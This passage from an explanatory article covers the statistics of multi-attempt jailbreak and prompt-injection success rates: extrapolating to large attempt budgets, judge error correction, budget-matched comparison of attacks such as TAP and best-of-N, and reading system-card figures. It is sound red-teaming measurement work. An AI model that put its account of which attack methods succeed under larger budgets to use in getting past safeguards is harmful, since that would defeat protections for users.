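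Biroli also found that the power-law exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. A model in which log p is roughly normally distributed across prompts would produce this rise, because very small values of p are then rarer than under any power law. Using 100 altered versions of each request, this model predicted the remaining safe share for up to 10,000 versions to within a factor of about 1.2 on two AI models, while SABER's beta distribution was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. But the fit used 300 outputs per version, or 30,000 per request, which is more than the number of attempts it was predicting. The judge was also unreliable. In a human check on one AI model, only 14% of the outputs the judge had flagged were harmful. With stricter labels, Biroli's model still had smaller errors than the beta distribution.

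### Prompts too safe to fail in the test

All these forecasts depend on prompts whose p is too small for the test to measure. Consider two benchmarks of 100 prompts. In both, 20 prompts have p = 0.1. The other 80 have p = 0 in benchmark A and p = 0.0001 in benchmark B.

| k | θ_k, benchmark A | θ_k, benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 13.1% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 20.8% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 27.6% |
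| 10,000 | 20.0% | 70.6% |
| 100,000 | 20.0% | over 99.9% |

With 100 outputs per prompt, the 80 safer prompts in B would produce no failures 45% of the time. The results would then look just like those from A, and any fitted model would give the same forecast for both benchmarks. At k = 10,000, that forecast would be wrong by at least 25 points for one of them.

SABER suggests adding a share of prompts with p = 0 to the beta distribution, so that θ_k can level off below 100%. This makes the model more realistic, but the same results still can't show whether the 80 prompts have p = 0.

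The bound based on f_1 shows how far we can extrapolate without assuming a distribution. If none of the 100 prompts has exactly one failure, the 95% upper bound on f_1 is about 3%. If we take θ_100 to be 0.2, θ_1000 is then at most about 0.47, but the bound on θ_10,000 is above 1, which is uninformative. A tenfold extrapolation is therefore uncertain but still informative, while a hundredfold one depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution.

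More sampling of the clean prompts would help to tell A from B. Another 375 outputs for each of the 80 prompts, or 30,000 outputs, would give a 95% chance of at least one failure if p is 0.0001. If all 30,000 were safe, p could still be one in a million, which would matter for a forecast over a million attempts. A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can instead use importance sampling to estimate each small p directly, so the forecast no longer needs an assumed distribution.

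## When can two multi-attempt rates be compared?

An unbiased estimate can still mislead a reader who compares it with one from another test, because the two tests may allow different numbers of attempts, use judges with different error rates, or count different things as failures.

### Curves that cross

The choice of k can decide which of two attacks looks stronger. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini using HarmBench requests. With one attempt, an attack that makes small random changes to the text succeeded less often than ADV-LLM, but with 15 attempts it succeeded more often. The ranking of models can also change, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after about 1,000 samples per query in Angell and colleagues' experiment.

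Two invented models show how this happens. Model A has p = 0.5 on a tenth of the prompts and p = 0 on the rest. Model B has p = 0.01 on every prompt.

| k | Averaged θ_k, model A | Averaged θ_k, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| 11 | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 63.4% |

A is five times as risky as B with one attempt, but B is six times as risky as A with 100 attempts. Both rankings are correct, because the ranking depends only on the average p at k = 1, but mostly on how many prompts have a p above roughly 1/k when k is large.

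The curves can't cross if one model's share of prompts with p above t is at least as large as the other's for every threshold t. Since 1 − (1 − p)^k rises with p, that model's θ_k is then at least as high at every k. You can't tell from a single published rate whether this condition holds, so it is better to publish the curve.

### Matching the budget

Attacks also differ in how many attempts they normally make, so published success rates often reflect different budgets. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every attack the same number of calls to the model under test for each request. Each separately generated response counts as one call, including refusals and any responses the attack uses to warm up. Testing on a request stops at the first success or when the budget runs out. As with other first-failure logs, the share of requests broken within b calls is then an unbiased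 estimate of the success rate at b calls, for every b up to the budget, even if the attack learns from earlier replies to the same request.

The researchers tested 11 attacks on 200 HarmBench requests. Against Llama-3.1-8B, an attack called TAP, which uses a second language model to refine its prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls. Best-of-N, which sends random variations of a request, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the order reversed, with best-of-N succeeding on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. The order also depended on the model. At 100 calls, best-of-N beat TAP on three of the five models tested, but on GPT-4o it succeeded on only 54.5% of requests, compared with 85.0% for TAP.

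He et al. prefer to measure an attack's budget in calls to the target model rather than in total computing, because every attack has to call the target and outsiders can't see how much computing a commercial model uses. But attacks that make the same number of calls can use different amounts of computing. The ReNeLLM attack needed only 3.9 calls to the target on average, but its own language model often rewrote a prompt several times before sending it, so they count those extra calls separately. They acknowledge that their budget leaves out text length, the price of access and the work of writing templates by hand, and that it doesn't yet cover multi-turn conversations.

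### How judge errors grow with k

Even with the same k, two rates may differ because of the judge. Let s be the share of unsafe outputs that the judge flags, and f the share of safe outputs that it flags by mistake. An output is unsafe with probability p, and the judge then flags it with probability s. It is safe with probability 1 − p, and the judge then flags it with probability f. The observed failure rate is therefore

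q = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

A tester who counts flags estimates q. If the judge's errors are independent across outputs, the subset estimator gives an unbiased estimate of 1 − (1 − q)^k, which may be far from θ_k.

| Model and judge | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01, perfect judge | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| p = 0, judge with f = 0.01 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
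| p = 0.01, judge with s = 0.5 and f = 0 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |

At k = 100, the model that never fails scores 63% because of false alarms, so it looks worse than the model with p = 0.01 whose judge misses half of all failures. Missed failures matter less as k grows, because the judge has more chances to catch at least one failure on an unsafe prompt, but false alarms keep accumulating.

The 63% is the worst case for an average f of 0.01, and the rate would be lower if false alarms clustered on a few prompts. If the judge always flagged the refusals to one prompt in a hundred and never made a mistake elsewhere, the safe model would score 1% at every k. Real false alarms seem to cluster. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 of Llama-3's responses that a human reader had not counted as harmful.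 Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

A judge can also favour one model over another while being equally accurate on both. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, yet the observed failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for example, s is 0.76 and f is 0.16 on the first system, and s is 0.9 and f is 0.3 on the second. They cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

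### Correcting for the judge

If s and f are known and s is larger than f, the tester can solve the equation for p:

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

There is also an unbiased correction for θ_k, which is simplest when s = 1. An output then goes unflagged only if it is safe and the judge makes no mistake, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The expected share of groups of k without a flag is (1 − p)^k (1 − f)^k, so dividing by the second factor gives

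θ̂_k = 1 − [C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)] / (1 − f)^k,

where c is now the number of flagged outputs. For s below 1, the tester can replace each label x (1 if flagged, 0 if not) with (x − f)/(s − f), which has expectation p, and average over groups in the same way as for importance-weighted scores. Both versions assume that the errors are independent, with the same s and f for every output.

The correction removes the bias but magnifies the noise. With f = 0.01, it multiplies errors in the unflagged share by 2.7 at k = 100 and by about 23,000 at k = 1,000. For a safe prompt with n = 200 and k = 100, the estimate is −1.73 if the judge flags no outputs, −0.37 if it flags one, 0.32 if it flags two and 0.66 if it flags three. These estimates average out to the true value of 0 over many tests, but a tester can learn very little from a single one.

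The tester also has to know f very precisely when failures are rare. Suppose p is 0.001 and f is about 0.01. To estimate f with a standard error of 0.0005, which is still half of p, people would have to label about 40,000 safe outputs.

Having people check only the flagged outputs takes less work. This gives the judge's *precision*, v, the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) uses this approach. If the judge flagged K outputs for a prompt, the corrected chance that at least one was unsafe is 1 − (1 − v)^K, and the paper averages this over prompts. With v = 0.14, as in Biroli's human check, one flag counts as 0.14 of a success and ten flags as 0.78. The 0.78 is too high if all ten flagged outputs are the same refusal, misread each time.

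A judge's precision measured on one model doesn't carry over to a safer one. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the same judge has a precision of 91% if p is 0.1 and 8% if p is 0.001. An attack that searches for outputs the judge will flag can also lower precision, because it finds false positives along with real failures.

Checking only the flagged outputs doesn't reveal the failures that the judge missed. Precision times the flag rate q equals p·s, the true failure rate times the judge's sensitivity, so the tester learns that product but not p. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 1,000 outputs and people confirm that 15 are unsafe. The other 980 could contain no failures or hundreds. The tester has to check a random sample of them to find out. If 300 sampled outputs are all safe, the 95% upper bound on the share of unflagged outputs that are unsafe is about 1%. The overall failure rate could then be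 as high as about 2.5%, compared with the 1.5% confirmed.

### The same outputs under different judges

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 completions from HarmBench. Three people had labelled each one, and the majority decided. The published figures imply that 270 completions were harmful, or 45% of the total, and give these error rates:

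| Judge | Unsafe outputs caught, s | Safe outputs flagged, f | Share of all outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 0.9% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 0.6% | 3% |

The first judge is a classifier trained for the task, and the other three are small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. Gao did not tune the prompts, so better wording might have caught more failures. Adding one sentence of refusal before unchanged harmful text made the three general models reverse between 39% and 88% of their correct "harmful" verdicts. Two target models that differ only in how often they open with an apology could therefore get very different scores.

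Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B it gives 8%, because that judge errs mainly by missing failures. The correction applies to a share of outputs and can't be applied directly to θ_k, which depends on how many outputs the judge flagged for each prompt.

Error rates from one test may be badly wrong for another. Wan and colleagues applied eight judges to 1,040 responses from Llama-2 and Llama-3 under an automated attack, and one author labelled them all. The HarmBench classifier caught 27 of the 48 harmful outputs (56%) and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the others. Correcting its count with Gao's error rates would give a failure rate of about −16%, when the human figure is 4.6%. At k = 10, a safe model would score 82% with Gao's f and 6% with the f from Wan's test.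 Plain refusals are probably easier to judge than the harmless completions in Gao's data, and the two studies may also have defined harm differently. It is safest to measure s and f on a sample from the test itself, separately for each model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, did this with 600 human-labelled outputs. Their judge missed 23.6% of true failures, and its error rates varied by model and topic.

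Changing the judge can reverse a comparison. In Wan and colleagues' test, human labels gave rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The classifier had missed many of Llama-3's answers to requests for misinformation, and the moderation tool had flagged Llama-3's refusals. Only the moderation tool's difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, all eight judges agreed that one attack was far stronger than another, with gaps of 58 to 91 percentage points. This suggests that a poor judge is less likely to reverse a large difference than one of a few points.

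### Agreeing on what to measure

Some disagreements between judges come from different ideas of harm. In an example from Wan and colleagues, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two judges flagged the story for violence, and two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on adversarial testing and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

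Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing. To check this, researchers have to define what counts as success, which population of requests they care about, and what resources the attacker has. *Measurement validity* requires that the reported rates accurately measure those quantities. More samples can't make up for a failure of either condition. For example, comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one wouldn't show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part.

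A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B gave success rates of 89% for generation exploitation and 31% for GCG. But generation exploitation sampled 392 responses per request (eight under each of 49 settings) and kept the most promising, while GCG got one response. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts would be 98%. The two reported rates therefore can't show which attack is more effective.

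The researchers repeated part of that experiment on two Llama 2 models. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes left the average nearly the same, but a small chance per response becomes a much larger chance over 49 responses.

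They then sent 160 plain requests, without any attack, 50 times each to Llama 2 7B at temperature 2. At least one response succeeded for 83% of requests. In an earlier study, attacks got about 50 attempts per request and plain requests got only one. The best of the 17 attacks reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Still, a new attack should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts per request.

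Matching the number of attempts, k, isn't always enough to make two rates comparable. An attacker with limited access cares about success per call, while one with a private copy of the model may care only about computing time. Whether to match calls or computing time therefore depends on which attacker the comparison is meant to represent.

The same 160 requests illustrate a failure of measurement validity. They were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but some only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two clearly did not. A model that answers such requests gets a high "attack success" rate without doing anything unsafe.

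### What developers report

System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, use several of these measures. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives enough detail to reconstruct a multi-attempt rate. In its browser test, k and n are both ten, and the estimate of θ_10 is 10/110, or 9.1%. Some scenarios had several successes, so testing evidently continued after the first success. If the scenarios are independent draws, these counts give a 95% interval of about 4% to 16%.

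Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the card for Claude Opus 5. An attacker has a 0.2% chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the chance is 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures share a benchmark and a k, so they are much easier to compare than rates from separate cards. The quoted results omit n, the estimator, the stopping rule and any interval, so readers can't tell how much of a small gap, such as 2.0% against 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, could be due to chance.

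OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports success per attempt. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, in which the instructions are hidden in material the model reads. That 3.77% can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0%, because the first is a rate for one attempt, the second is a rate for 15, and they come from different tests. Comparing them could make the two models look close, when Sol's rate within 15 attempts on the shared benchmark is ten times that of Opus 5.

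Earlier cards varied just as much. A June 2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that OpenAI disclosed only one prompt injection result for GPT-5.5, a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks. The same article reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. Two rates can therefore be compared only if they were measured with the same safeguards as well as the same k.

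Some published claims about the newest models are rankings. Anthropic states that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test the company reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Readers need to know the number of attempts, k, used for such rankings because the order can change with k.

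Comparing a rate of zero with another rate also requires knowing the sample size. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a random sample of similar ones, an attacker with the same number of attempts could still break up to 2.3% of similar scenarios (95% upper bound).

### Comparing models on the same prompts

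When a tester tests two models on the same m prompts, they can subtract one model's subset estimate from the other's for each prompt, then average the m differences. They calculate the standard error from these differences, as for any benchmark average. It is usually smaller than with two separate samples of prompts, because a prompt that is risky for one model tends to be risky for the other, and subtraction removes this shared variation.

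Suppose 100 prompts are drawn at random from a benchmark. For half of the benchmark's prompts, the chance p that a single output is unsafe is 0 for both models. For the other half, p is 0.2 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. At k = 10, the average chance of at least one unsafe output is 44.6% for the first model and 32.6% for the second. With 100 outputs per prompt, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points if both models get the same prompts and 5.6 points if each gets its own random set. Separate sets would need about 14 times as many prompts to reach the same standard error as shared prompts.

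If each prompt gives a single yes or no, the matching method is McNemar's test. It ignores the prompts on which both models had the same result and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin flips would. It can also compare two attacks on one model. In He and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B, best-of-N failed to break 8 of the 200 requests and TAP failed to break 17. If TAP failed on those same eight, the attacks' results differ on nine requests, and best-of-N succeeded on all nine. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If the failures didn't overlap, the results differ on 25 requests, with best-of-N succeeding on 17 and TAP on 8. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The two success rates alone can't distinguish these cases, so testers should publish results for each prompt.

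Even a paired comparison is weak evidence when a test has very few prompts. An earlier VentureBeat article reports that, in a computer-use test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later computer-use test. If this test also had 14 scenarios, the safeguards' apparent benefit comes from a net difference of three. Even if the results differed in only three scenarios, all in the safeguards' favor, chance alone would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, a quarter of the time.

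Pairing also does not remove bias that affects the two models differently. If the judge misreads one model's refusals, that error remains in the paired differences. If a tester selected prompts because they drew unsafe outputs from one model, that model will look worse than a rival that was not used in the selection. A fair comparison needs prompts chosen without using either model's results, or new outputs from both models on prompts chosen in the same way for each.
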